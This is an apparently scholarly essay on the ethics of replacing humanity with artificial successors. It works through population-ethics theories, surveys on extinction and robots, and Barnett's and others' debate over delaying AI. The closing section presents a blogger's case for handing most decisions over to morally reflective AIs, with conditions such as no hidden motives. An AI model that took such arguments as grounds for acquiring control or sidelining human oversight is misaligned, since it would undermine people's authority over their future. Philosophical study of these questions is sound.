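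Artificial successors are easier to imagine as utility monsters, partly because there could be so many of them. Parfit pointed out that a vast population can be a utility monster even if each life in it is barely worth living. Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, argues that a monster's welfare need not be high, as long as it rises steeply with each extra unit of resources. Suppose every loaf of bread adds 3 units to Ann's welfare and 1 to Ben's. Total welfare is highest if Ann gets all the bread, even if she is so ill that she remains worse off than Ben. Ponthiere uses the term "collective utility monster" for a group that would get almost everything under utilitarianism.

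Nozick's utility monster takes resources from people who already exist. In Shiller's handover, the people who go without are mostly future humans who are never born, so it is harder to say who has a complaint.

### Ten successors for one human

Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, asks whether someone who judges outcomes only by welfare can object to replacing humans. He assumes that the successors are certainly conscious, and that the resources for one happy human could support ten of them, each with 100 times the human's welfare. They might experience hundreds of subjective years in a short time, or feel pleasures that no human can. Under the principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, replacing one happy human with ten such successors always makes the outcome better, if everything else stays the same.

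Suppose we start with 100 humans and apply the principle repeatedly. The first swap leaves 99 humans and ten successors, the second leaves 98 humans and 20 successors, and the hundredth leaves 1,000 successors and no humans. Each population is better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the population without humans is the best.

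The best-known theories of population value favour every one of these swaps. Someone might naturally accept the first 99 and refuse the last, because only the last ends humanity, but this requires a theory on which a swap's value depends on how many humans are left. The table gives the human a welfare of 1 and each successor a welfare of 100.

| Theory | Value of one human | Value of ten successors |
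|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1 | 1,000 |
| Average view | 1 | 100 |
| Priority to the worse off, using square roots | 1 | 100 |
| The same priority, with no value above the human's level | 1 | 10 |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 0.5 | 995 |

The average view ranks outcomes by their average welfare, which also rises with every swap in a mixed population. Prioritarians give more weight to the welfare of the worse off. One way to do this is to take the square root of each person's welfare before adding, so that raising someone from 0 to 1 counts as much as raising someone else from 1 to 4. This shrinks the successors' advantage from a thousandfold to a hundredfold. Hong points out that even a prioritarian who saw no value in welfare above the human level would favour the swap, since ten lives at that level are better than one.

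On a critical-level theory, adding a life makes the outcome better only if its welfare exceeds some positive level *c*. The human contributes 1 − *c* and the ten successors together contribute 10 × (100 − *c*), so the swap is an improvement whenever *c* is below 111. Avoiding that conclusion therefore requires a critical level higher than the successors' own welfare of 100. If *c* is 112, for example, the human contributes −111 and the successors −120. Keeping the human is then better than the swap, but an empty world is better than both.

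Critical-level theories can also rank adding people who suffer above adding a larger number of people with good lives, an unpleasant result that Arrhenius (2008) shows in *Life Extension versus Replacement*. With *c* at 112, adding one person with a welfare of −100 lowers the value of the outcome by 212, while adding two happy humans lowers it by 222.

Species-neutrality alone doesn't imply Beneficent Replacement. As the earlier example of S+ showed, it favours replacing a human with one happier successor. But a species-neutral person could accept that and still reject replacing each human with ten, because the other nine are additional beings. They might think that adding happy beings is no improvement, or even that it makes a crowded world worse.

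### Refusing to compare

On a strong person-affecting view, even the first swap is not an improvement. Existing isn't better for the ten successors, because they would not have been worse off if they had never existed. Hong argues that a defender of this view can't call the two outcomes equally good either. If they were equally good, a happier version of the new world would be better than the original without being better for anyone, as with S+. He concludes that, on this view, any two outcomes with different populations must be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

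A strong person-affecting view makes many outcomes incomparable. Hong illustrates the drawback with a version of Parfit's non-identity problem, which arises when our choices affect who will exist. If people now alive conserve their resources, both they and future people will have a welfare of 100. If they exploit their resources, they will have 110, but different people will exist in the future and have only 50. Most of us think it would be better to conserve, but a strong person-affecting view can't support this, because nobody in the poorer future would have been better off in the richer one.

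The view also protects humanity less than it first appears to. If a human future and a successor future are incomparable, the successor future isn't worse. On the version Hong describes, this would be true even if somebody killed everyone now alive to make room for the successors, because the two populations would still differ. A defender of the view could condemn the act of killing but could not say that it made the outcome worse.

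Weaker versions avoid these results by treating effects on particular people as one consideration among several. But then total or average welfare can also count, so Beneficent Replacement may still be true. Hong also mentions a theory of Ralf Bader's on which we can compare different populations if they are the same size. On this theory, a swap of ten for one would not count as an improvement, but a swap of one for one presumably could, so eight billion happier successors could still be an improvement on eight billion humans.

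### Fairness between groups

Hong proposes group prioritarianism, which treats welfare as the only value but gives priority to groups that have less of it. One of his examples is a choice between a nature reserve and a shopping mall. The reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of welfare each per year, for a total of 500. The mall would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each, for a total of 1,000, but would destroy the bears' habitat. Someone who thinks the mall would be worse might be giving extra weight to the bears as a group. But the value of biodiversity, or what the bears would lose as individuals, could also explain this judgement, so the example supports the theory only modestly.

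To work out the value of an outcome, we add up the welfare in each group, apply a function with diminishing returns to each total, and add the results. Hong's first choice of function is the square root. Suppose humans have *x*% of all resources and get 1 unit of welfare from each percentage point, while successors get 1,000. The value of the outcome is then

√*x* + √(1,000 × (100 − *x*)).

At the best division, moving a tiny amount of resources from one group to the other makes no difference to total value. Extra resources add value at the rate 1/(2√*x*) when they go to humans and √1,000/(2√(100 − *x*)) when they go to successors. These rates are equal when 100 − *x* = 1,000*x*, or *x* is about 0.1, so humans should get about 0.1% of the resources and successors 99.9%. If the successors were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get 0.01%, which matches a rough guess Nick Bostrom and Carl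 Shulman made in 2020.

If the Earth's resources would otherwise support eight billion people, 0.1% of those resources would support about eight million. The best division under group prioritarianism with square roots therefore includes something like the token human population that Shiller would allow. Removing even that population would lower the value only from 316.4 to 316.2, or about one part in 2,000.

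On this formula, leaving humans more than about 0.4% of the resources is worse than human extinction. If they kept 1%, the value would be 315.6, lower than if they kept none. In the sequence that began with 100 humans, the last one uses 1% of the resources, so replacing her with ten successors would still be an improvement. The square root makes the final swap a loss only if the sequence begins with more than 250 humans, because the last one then uses less than about 0.4%.

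Hong notes that a function with faster diminishing returns, the natural logarithm, gives humans a much larger share. The value is then ln *x* + ln(1,000 × (100 − *x*)). Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the successors' efficiency adds the same constant, ln 1,000, to the value of every division and doesn't affect which is best. The value is therefore highest when *x* × (100 − *x*) is highest. This happens at *x* = 50, so humans would get half of everything even if the successors were a million times as efficient.

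But the logarithm falls without limit as a group's welfare approaches zero, so a universe full of blissful successors but no humans would be worse than one with one mildly contented human and one mildly contented machine. Adding 1 to each group's welfare before taking the logarithm removes this problem and gives humans a share of about 49.5%. The human share can be a thousandth or about a half, depending on the function, and the only apparent reason to choose one function over another is that we prefer its result.

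### Which groups count

The answer depends just as much on how we divide beings into groups. Group prioritarianism favours complete replacement both when everyone belongs to a single group, because it then becomes something like the total view, and when each being is its own group, because it then becomes ordinary prioritarianism.

Hong suggests that a division matters morally if it helps explain large differences in welfare, as the division between humans and successors would. But artificial minds might differ from each other as much as they differ from us. If they formed ten equally efficient groups, the square-root formula would cut the human share from 0.1% to 0.01%. If humans formed ten groups instead, our combined share would rise to about 1%.

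He accepts that a clever opponent could invent silly groups, such as everyone with exactly Bob's level of welfare. He replies that we can't decide which groups matter without relying on our judgements about which distributions are better. He compares this to the philosopher David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Lewis held that their truth depends on how similar other possible worlds are to ours, but we have to use our judgements about counterfactuals to decide which kinds of similarity matter. This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but if we treat humans as a separate group because we already think humanity should survive, the theory can't be independent evidence for that belief.

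Group prioritarianism also doesn't imply that human lives are better than other lives. Swapping the labels "human" and "successor" without changing either group's efficiency would leave the formula's result the same. Under this theory, humans would be wrong to drive the last, inefficient successors to extinction for the same reason that successors would be wrong to do this to us. Someone could therefore object to losing one of two kinds of being without preferring either kind.

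### Minds that do not exist yet

So far the formula has allowed adding a group to make a world better. Hong shows that this can wrongly count oppression as an improvement because it creates a new group. Imagine a society with 1,000 units of welfare that begins to oppress its bald members slightly, until they form a separate group. The bald group now has 499 units and everyone else together has 500. Total welfare has fallen, but the value on the square-root formula has risen from 31.6 to 44.7.

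To avoid this, Hong adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, which makes outcomes with different groups incomparable. He admits that it has an awkward result of its own, since dividing the society through oppression would no longer make it better but would not make it worse either. The principle also limits what he can say about replacement. He considers three futures that are open to us:

- humans continue and never create successors;
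- humans create successors and share the world with them;
- humans create successors, who then replace them.

Humans exist at some time in all three futures, but successors exist only in the futures with sharing or replacement. Hong can therefore say that replacement is worse than sharing, but not that replacement is worse than never creating the successors, because those two futures contain different groups.

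This rules out the handover for someone who wants the best available outcome and knows that sharing is possible. But if the successors were certain to take everything, the choice would be between a human future and replacement, which are incomparable under the theory. The people most worried about replacement often doubt that sharing would last, and the theory gives them no reason to think that building the successors would lead to a worse outcome.

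Hong wants the theory to count the welfare a group has had throughout its history, because this would explain why we might owe reparations to a group whose ancestors suffered. This creates a further difficulty, because humans have already had some welfare and their successors would start with none. On the square-root formula, if humans have already enjoyed more than a thousandth of the welfare that an all-human future would contain, the best division of the remaining resources leaves future humans with nothing. Hong could avoid this by counting only welfare from now on, but then he could no longer explain reparations this way.

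### Longer lives or new lives

Many people think it is better to extend a happy life than to create a new one, even if the total welfare is the same. This might seem a reason to keep humanity going rather than replace it with other beings. Arrhenius tests the idea on two populations. In one, five billion people live for 100 years and then another five billion live for 100 years. In the other, the first five billion live for 200 years and nobody follows. Every year of life has the same welfare. On the total view, the two populations are equally good, provided a longer life has no value beyond the welfare of its years.

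A critical-level theory favours the second population, whose members live longer, because it subtracts *c* once for every person and that population has half as many people. It would favour the second population just as much if the two had no members in common, so the preference doesn't come from giving extra weight to people who already exist.

Arrhenius finds a better explanation in a view he calls Comparativism, on which an outcome is worse if people in it are worse off than they could have been. The first five billion lose a century if others replace them, whereas nobody loses anything by never existing. But enough new people can outweigh this harm, whatever finite weight we give it. In his example, ten existing people can either have a welfare of 10 each, for a total of 100, or have 1 each and share the world with 200 new people who also have 1 each. The second outcome contains 210 units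 of welfare. Subtracting 90 for the harm to the original ten leaves 120, so the second outcome is still better, even though the original ten lose nine-tenths of their welfare.

We could instead say that no number of new lives can outweigh harm to someone who will exist either way. This would rule out a handover that made even one member of the last human generation worse off. But Arrhenius points out that it would also make one extra pinprick for an existing person worse than creating a vast number of future people with lives barely worth living instead of other people with excellent lives.

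Comparativism protects people who would exist in both outcomes, but future humans would exist only if humanity continued. Humanity continues by creating new people, just as a handover creates new minds. Once the last generation has died, no one is left who could have been better off in the other future, so Comparativism ranks what follows by total welfare alone. Its preference for extending lives is a reason not to kill anyone, but it doesn't favour a human child over an artificial one.

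It is also unclear whether the preference is about outcomes. Arrhenius discusses the philosopher John Broome's example of a couple who can either prolong their child's life or have another baby. Most people would tell them to help the child they have. But Krister Bykvist suggests that we may be thinking of what parents owe their existing children, in which case we are judging what the couple should do, not which outcome is better.

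### If happiness is not what matters

All these theories measure outcomes by welfare, but a theory can be species-neutral without doing so. Parfit thought that two groups would agree with him about the destruction of humanity. Utilitarians would regret the loss of happiness. Others, who see little value in the mere sum of happiness, would regret the loss of what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called the "ideal goods", which Parfit lists as the sciences, the arts and moral progress towards a wholly just world community. He thought that their highest achievements still lay ahead.

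Nothing in this list is obviously reserved for humans. A proof is just as good if an octopus finds it, and a community of artificial minds could treat its members justly. Someone who cares most about these goods may welcome successors who would continue our sciences and arts, and perhaps take them further than we could. But that person would have no reason to welcome ten successors who were blissfully happy and never made or discovered anything. On this view, Beneficent Replacement is false, although species-neutrality may be true.

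Moral progress is more complicated, because how a community came about may affect how just it is. If successors drove humans out, their world might not be wholly just even if they later treated each other fairly. But the same is true of a human society that took its land from other humans, so the objection is to the injustice, whatever kind of being benefits from it.

Other philosophers have looked for the value of our future in reasoning. In the 2025 paper *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, Owen Clifton considers the view that postponing extinction matters if it ensures that rational activity continues. If this view is right, rational successors could supply what mattered about us. Anyone who still thought a world with only these successors was worse would need to find something else missing from it, such as humanity, if humanity is valuable for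 its own sake.

Clifton argues against the view by adapting a common objection to utilitarianism, that we have reason to make existing people happy but not to create happy people. He thinks a similar objection is even stronger for rationality. We should teach children to think, but it doesn't follow that we should have children so that there will be more thinking. If he is right, the value of rational activity gives us no reason to create thinkers, artificial or human.

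He also objects that utilitarians can't explain why losing a utopia would be terrible while losing a dystopia would not, since a large enough dystopia could contain more happiness overall. An appeal to rational activity seems to face the same difficulty, because the officials of an efficient tyranny, human or artificial, may spend all day reasoning. Someone who would regret losing a just society of artificial minds, but not a human tyranny of the same size, is judging the two futures by how their members live together.

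## What people say when surveyed about extinction and replacement

Arguments about replacement often appeal to what most people think, and psychologists have recently begun to survey them. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public in Britain and the United States about a version of Parfit's comparison between peace and two nuclear wars. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and reduced the share of people killed in the lesser one from 99% to 80% to make recovery more believable.

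Schubert and colleagues asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, and those who did then said whether the difference between no catastrophe and 80% was greater or smaller than the difference between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they thought the second difference was greater, as Parfit would have. Parfit correctly expected most people to disagree with him. Only 50 of the 213 British participants who answered this question, or 23%, found extinction uniquely bad.

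Other participants read altered versions. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people, and in another they made people sterile. A third added a reminder that humanity could recover from the lesser catastrophe and have a long future, but would have none if everyone died. In a fourth, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless everyone died. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the usual order.

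| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes kill people | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Catastrophes kill zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Catastrophes make people sterile | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

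The samples contained 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people whose main cause was reducing existential risk. In the two public samples, all the differences from the basic version were statistically significant except the effect of sterilisation in the United States, which was nearly significant (p = 0.059).

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the victims, and that the death of 80% of humanity involves nearly as many victims as the death of everyone. When nobody dies, or when the dead are zebras, people give less weight to the victims and more to the loss of the future. But people are used to hearing about endangered animals as species, so the zebra result may instead reflect some people's regret at losing a kind of animal.

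No version includes a successor to humanity, so they all concern extinction without replacement. The version with a very good future also combines several losses. Participants read that if everyone died, there would be no more humans and all human knowledge and culture would disappear, and they could infer that no more happy lives would follow. Someone who holds the total view, someone who values the arts and sciences, and someone loyal to the human species could all have given the same answer for different reasons.

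### Reasons for calling extinction bad

Most, but not all, people surveyed think that human extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, 69% and 66% said it would be bad, as did 70% of 143 people in China. Between 21% and 27% in each sample said it would be neither good nor bad, and fewer than 10% said it would be good.

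American respondents most strongly endorsed three reasons why extinction would be bad: it would destroy all human progress, breach our duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to those who died. At least some of these worries might not apply if benevolent successors replaced us. The successors could continue our science, and if the last humans died of old age, nobody would suffer a violent death. It is harder to say whether successors would count as the future generations we have a duty to protect, and Coleman and colleagues did not ask.

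Most respondents had imagined a catastrophe with great suffering. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they called extinction bad even without suffering. Pain therefore explains only part of their judgment, and we still don't know whether they would miss human beings in particular or would regret any future without good lives.

### Humans and other minds

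Other experiments test whether people favour humans over other beings. Pigs and dogs are poor stand-ins for successors because their minds are simpler than ours, so a preference for humans might be a preference for more complex minds. Caviola, Everett and Faber tried to separate the two in a 2019 experiment. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in that experiment showed more moral concern for humans with severe mental disabilities than for more intelligent monkeys. Species membership can explain that preference and intelligence can't, although people might also have been thinking of the disabled humans' families.

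In *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (2022), Kahane and Caviola asked 918 people to imagine a virus that threatened 100 individuals. Developing a vaccine meant infecting and killing ten healthy members of the same species. Participants rated killing ten humans to save 100 at 2.85 on average, on a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong) to 7 (absolutely right). The same sacrifice scored 4.33 for pandas and 4.85 for pigs, close to the midpoint of "neither right nor wrong". About two-thirds of participants said that killing the ten humans would be wrong however many humans it saved.

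These are judgments about actions, not outcomes. They suggest that people would object much more strongly to killing humans to make room for happier beings than to replacing one pig with another, but they are not evidence that people think a world of happy humans is better than a world of equally happy successors.

The preference for humans also seems to grow with age. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* describes a study by Wilks and colleagues in which American children aged five to nine were as likely to save dogs and pigs as humans. Adults would save one human over 100 pigs. According to the same paper, researchers in Poland have replicated the finding. Kahane and Caviola think that giving humans full priority over animals probably emerges only in early adulthood. Adults may have learned how much richer human lives are, or they may have absorbed a prejudice. A survey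 can't settle which explanation is right, since its result would depend on whether children or adults took it.

Surveys can still show where philosophers misjudge what people think. Kagan, for example, expected most people to be comfortable killing one rabbit to save five, but the near-neutral scores for animals suggest that people are more hesitant. Kahane and Caviola say such findings can't refute a moral theory, but can remove the support it gets from seeming to match common sense.

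The experiments closest to the handover concern robots. De Freitas and colleagues interviewed people about imaginary robots that would be indistinguishable from humans in every way. Most interviewees still preferred humans. Many said this was because living things have inherent value, or because robots would lack consciousness, a soul or empathy, although the interviewers had assured them there would be no difference. In an experiment with 204 people, participants felt less comfortable about interacting with the person in a photograph if the researchers said the person was an advanced robot.

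In another experiment, people were more comfortable with robots presented as capable of consciousness, but they still worried about human distinctiveness. So doubts about machine consciousness seem to explain only part of the aversion. De Freitas and colleagues think people deny that robots are conscious because they wish to favour their own species, but the doubt could also be sincere, since nobody knows how to verify that a machine is conscious. Also, most of their experiments were about robots as employees, and a customer can dislike a robot shop assistant without thinking that a planet of happy robots would be worse than one of happy humans.

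### Adding happy lives

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tested whether ordinary people think that creating happy people makes the world better. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and then to judge whether adding one more person would make it better or worse. On a scale where 4 meant "equally good" and 7 "much better", adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy person scored 3.08.

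These answers count against the idea that a strong person-affecting view is common sense. In later experiments, participants preferred populations with more total welfare and also those with higher average welfare. Both preferences favour Hong's swap of one human for ten much happier successors. But the newcomers in these experiments were people, and they didn't replace anyone.

Participants also gave suffering extra weight. When Caviola and colleagues described happiness and suffering as equally intense, people on average required about 62% of a population to be happy before they thought its existence was good overall, which the researchers put at roughly one and a half times as much happiness as suffering. That weighting would reverse the ranking of the two futures in Suboptimal Earth, where the invented figures were 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering for humanity, and 200 and 120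 for its successors. If each unit of suffering counts one and a half times, the human future is worth 40 and the successors' future only 20. Participants disagreed a lot, though, and 37% of them thought that 50% or 51% was enough.

The public may care less than believers in the total view about how many successors there would be. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey of 198 Britons in which 69% preferred a population of 2 million living for 100 years to one of 64 million living for 75 years, even though the larger population would have 24 times as many years of life. Some respondents may have worried about overcrowding, but the result suggests that many people would not accept a handover merely because it allowed more lives.

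### Polls about a future with AI

Recent polls ask about artificial minds more directly, but they don't describe replacement. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies present as success. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist at all. Humanity survives in these futures, so the answers are better evidence of views on self-government than on extinction. Respondents were in the same position as the humans whom Williams's benevolent aliens proposed to manage.

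ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticised the presentation of an earlier Blue Rose survey for emphasising the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be "mostly harmful". In the same survey, 44% of Americans were optimistic about the future of AI and 41% were pessimistic.

The Sentience Institute, a think tank, has asked Americans about sentient machines since 2021. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) describes its survey as nationally representative. *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that in the latest results, 85% wanted sentient AI to be subservient to humans and only 37% would include AI in humanity's "moral circle". Almost 69% agreed with the statement "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". Someone might support that ban out of fear of the machines or fear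 that people would mistreat them.

More than 82% of respondents in the same survey expected sentient machines to harm humans, up from 69% in 2021. Most Americans would therefore have to set aside this expectation to answer a question about kind and happy artificial successors. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. That figure measures how many people fear such an outcome, not what they would think of the successors' lives.

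### A survey that would test species-neutrality

No published survey seems to have asked people to compare a human future with a successor future of equal value. A researcher could do so by adapting the story of the alien settlers, in which a natural condition makes humans infertile. Each participant would rate one of five futures from 0 to 100:

- people recover their fertility and humanity continues;
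- nobody recovers and the Earth stays empty;
- a small, isolated human community escapes the condition and repopulates the Earth with its own language and customs;
- another biological species settles the Earth;
- conscious artificial minds settle the Earth.

The text would state that the four inhabited futures contain equally many lives, of the same length and happiness, and equally great science and art. Suppose the average ratings were 90 for recovery, 10 for the empty Earth, 75 for the isolated community, 70 for the other species and 50 for the artificial minds. The empty Earth would then rate 80 points below recovery, and the other species would make up 60 of those points. The isolated human community would rate 15 points below recovery, so the loss of familiar peoples and cultures would account for 15 of the remaining 20 points and the change of species for only 5.

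The average score for artificial minds could be misleading. An average of 50 might mean that everyone thought the artificial minds' future would be half as good as ours, or that half the participants gave it 90 and the other half gave it 10. The researcher should therefore publish the spread of answers as well as the average. Participants should also be able to say that two futures can't be compared. A separate question should ask whether it would be permissible to bring about the successors' future.

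The hardest part would be getting people to accept the description. Caviola and colleagues took unusual care over this in their experiment on happiness and suffering, and excluded the four people who rejected the assumption that the two were equally intense. Yet only 83% of the remaining participants later said they had assumed this while answering. Far more people would probably have trouble assuming that machines were conscious and happy. Excluding them could bias the results, because people who readily believe in happy machines may also be unusually fond of them. It would be better to publish the results both with and without the doubters.

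Another group could read the same story set on a distant planet, where one alien species replaces another. If participants rated replacement as a loss on Earth but not on the distant planet, attachment to humanity would be a likely explanation. If they rated it as an equal loss in both places, they would seem to value the survival of an existing species even when it isn't their own.

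## Explanations of the verdicts that leave species-neutrality standing

Someone could tell a researcher that every replacement of humanity would be a loss and still believe that a successor's good life is worth as much as a human's. They might object to how humanity ends, doubt that the successors would be as happy as described, or be biased towards whatever already exists. Species-neutrality about outcomes could be true in any of these cases.

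### How humanity ends

In 2017 Finneron-Burns considered four reasons why human extinction might be wrong:

- it would prevent millions of people from being born;
- it would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation;
- it would cause existing people pain or early death;
- it would cause them psychological trauma, such as grief and dread.

Finneron-Burns assessed these reasons using contractualism, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. A person can reasonably reject a principle only because of how it affects somebody. People who never exist bear no burden, and the loss of civilisation is not in itself a burden on anyone, so she accepted only the last two reasons. She concluded that extinction would not be wrong if it had no involuntary bad effects on people now alive.

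Under contractualism, the killing in Knutsson's cases would be wrong, but Shiller's voluntary handover would be permissible. This is compatible with species-neutrality, because contractualism is a theory of which acts are wrong, not which outcomes are better.

One can object that contractualism itself does not rule out claims by people who might never exist. If coming into existence can benefit a person, as Parfit thought, then a principle that permits humanity to die out by having no children denies that benefit to billions. But possible successors would have the same kind of claim, so replacing humans with them could satisfy as many of these claims as it denied. The objection therefore counts against extinction without replacement, but not against replacement.

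Torres sorts views about human extinction into three families. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in Going Extinct. On further-loss views, Being Extinct is also bad, because it deprives the world of things like happiness, art or science. On pro-extinctionist views, Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most people who hold these views oppose killing anyone to bring it about. Torres, who leans towards an equivalence view, imagines a catastrophe that gets worse with each death. When the last person dies, the badness levels off on an equivalence view, jumps on a further-loss view and falls on a pro-extinctionist one.

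Torres separates these views by imagining an artificial superintelligence that persuades everyone not to have children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. If its arguments are good and nobody is coerced, someone who holds an equivalence view has no grounds to object. Sidgwick would have objected, since he thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

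Not everyone who is species-neutral can accept an equivalence view, because it implies that an empty Earth is no loss either. Tännsjö and Tonn, who dread extinction without replacement, need a further-loss view. They can still agree that killing, coercion and grief would make a replacement bad, however well the successors lived. Torres calls this shared ground the "consensus view", and it doesn't give human lives more value than other lives.

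Grief is harder to remove from the scenario than killing. Torres suggests that the end of humanity would bring suffering that other disasters do not, since nobody could take comfort in thinking that it wasn't the end of the world. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that if people knew extinction was imminent, many would become despondent and lose interest in much of what gives their lives value. Even David Benatar, who thinks it is wrong to have children, allows that creating some new people might be justified if it made the last generations less miserable.

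Successors could relieve some of this suffering. The German philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would bring a "second death" to everyone who had already died, because nobody would be left to remember them. Successors who read human history could remember the dead, and they could also look after the last humans in old age.

The last humans might still grieve because there would be no more people like them. Their grief would be a real harm, but it could not be the whole reason the end of humanity was bad, since people grieve over what they already see as a loss. Their grief, like a reader's sorrow at the thought of our end, might be a response to a real loss of value or might only express an attachment.

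The AI researcher Matthew Barnett compares two scenarios to test how much people care about the species itself. In the first, everyone now alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens colonise the world. In the second, everyone lives through two hellish years and dies painfully, and an entirely different set of humans replaces them. Barnett suspects that most people would prefer the first scenario, even though humanity survives only in the second.

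He is probably right, but the result would show only that people care more about a century of happiness than about the species. A more informative test would give everyone the same 100 good years and the same painless death in both scenarios. Someone who still preferred the new humans to equally happy aliens could not be objecting to pain, coercion or the length of anyone's life. If nobody in either scenario grieved, the way humanity ended could not explain any of that preference.

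### Doubts about the successors

Barnett also argues that many people who want to delay advanced AI rely on a preference for the human species. He is criticizing an argument common among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to this argument, an existential catastrophe would destroy almost all future value, so even a small reduction in the risk matters more than reaching a good future sooner. Delaying AI would give researchers time to make it safer, so we should delay it.

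Barnett thinks the same reasoning works for an asteroid, because an asteroid that killed everyone would leave no civilisation behind, whereas AIs that drove us extinct might build one of their own. He agrees that extinction by AI would be a disaster for the people who died, but says it would destroy nearly all future value only if human lives count for more or an AI civilisation would be worth less for some other reason. A utilitarian could argue that AIs wouldn't be conscious, or that they would do less than humans to promote happiness. Barnett says people rarely defend these claims with evidence, and concludes that the usual case for delay rests on an unstated speciesist assumption.

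He adds that delay could do great harm to people now alive. Suppose a ten-year pause would halve a 2% risk of extinction, but AI could otherwise have led to medical advances that saved 68 million people a year. The pause would then reduce everyone's risk of dying by one percentage point, but 680 million people, about 8.3% of the world's population, would die who could have been saved. A critic replied that a pause would probably reduce the risk by notably more than one percentage point a year. Over ten years, that would save more people than would die because of the delay. So one can support a pause to protect people who already exist, without claiming that human lives are worth more than AI lives.

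Critics also objected that Barnett had no grounds for assuming that an AI civilisation would be about as valuable as ours. He replied that it could be much more valuable or much less, and that without better evidence we should suspend judgement. But as with Shiller's handover, the chance that the AIs would feel nothing lowers the expected value of their civilisation. A species-neutral person could therefore reasonably want humans to continue, unless conscious AIs would probably have much better lives than ours.

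Another reply is that AIs would not care about the things we care about, whereas our descendants will inherit many of our genes and much of our culture. Barnett answers that AIs will learn from human writing, and suggests testing the argument by replacing "human values" with "North American values". He also doubts that humans would use the future especially well. He points out that few people are total utilitarians and most eat meat, and he expects AIs under human control to mostly serve the consumption of people already alive.

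Christiano, who proposed the simulated civilisation, thinks it is misleading to imagine AIs as our children. He says we could just as accurately compare them to corporations, and imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and pursuing its own version of maximising profit. Barnett replies that even a being with a pointless goal might enjoy achieving it, just as a person can enjoy owning a luxury watch.

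Christiano's worry is compatible with species-neutrality, as is the fear that a crueller species might evolve after us. A human future with as little friendship, knowledge or joy as a universe of automated companies would be just as bad.

One of Barnett's critics openly preferred a continuing human civilisation to an AI civilisation that had killed all of humanity. Even this view combines a preference for humans with an objection to killing. Barnett is right that the usual case for delaying AI needs more than the claim that the future matters, but the missing premise need not be speciesist. It could be that killing a person of any species is wrong. That principle would let humans resist Williams's aliens, and it is also a non-utilitarian reason to delay dangerous AI.

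### What would remove the doubt?

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes conditions that AIs should meet before people trust them with the future. Bentham's Bulldog is the pseudonym of a blogger who wrote the piece while visiting the research organisation Forethought. The piece proposes handing over most important decisions, not ending humanity, so it is closer to management by Williams's benevolent aliens than to Shiller's handover.

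We would first need strong evidence that the AIs had no hidden motives. They would also have to be good at moral philosophy, willing to revise their values for good reasons, stable in their preferences and intelligent enough for the decisions they would make. They should already have a good record on less important decisions, such as how to run a company.

The argument for the handoff is that humans would probably waste most of the future's potential value. Even a small mistake in moral theory could lose a great deal of that value. For instance, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that the best future on a critical-level theory might have only about 1% of the value that is possible on the total view. Bentham's Bulldog also guesses that a future shaped by a compromise between reasonable moral views would be worth less than a tenth of the best possible future, and that a future nobody steers by any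 moral view would be worth less than a tenth of the compromise. If so, the unguided future that Bentham's Bulldog expects under human control would be worth less than 1% of the best one.

These figures are guesses, and the conditions would be hard to check. The AIs are supposed to hold some moral views that no human holds, so we couldn't treat every disagreement with us as a mistake. Philosophers could examine the AIs' arguments, but they might miss a flaw in a very persuasive one. A cautious person could therefore still have some doubts even if the AIs passed every test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. This would limit the damage on Earth if the handoff went badly, provided the AIs kept to the agreement.

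Bentham's Bulldog also considers people who might dislike a future that is in fact good. They may care about particular things, such as wild forests, without caring about whatever turns out to be best. He replies that we have reason to want what we would want if we knew more and had thought harder, just as someone unknowingly about to drink poison has reason to put down the glass. Whether or not this persuades them, people who accept that the AIs' future is better and still don't want it are not resisting because they doubt its value.

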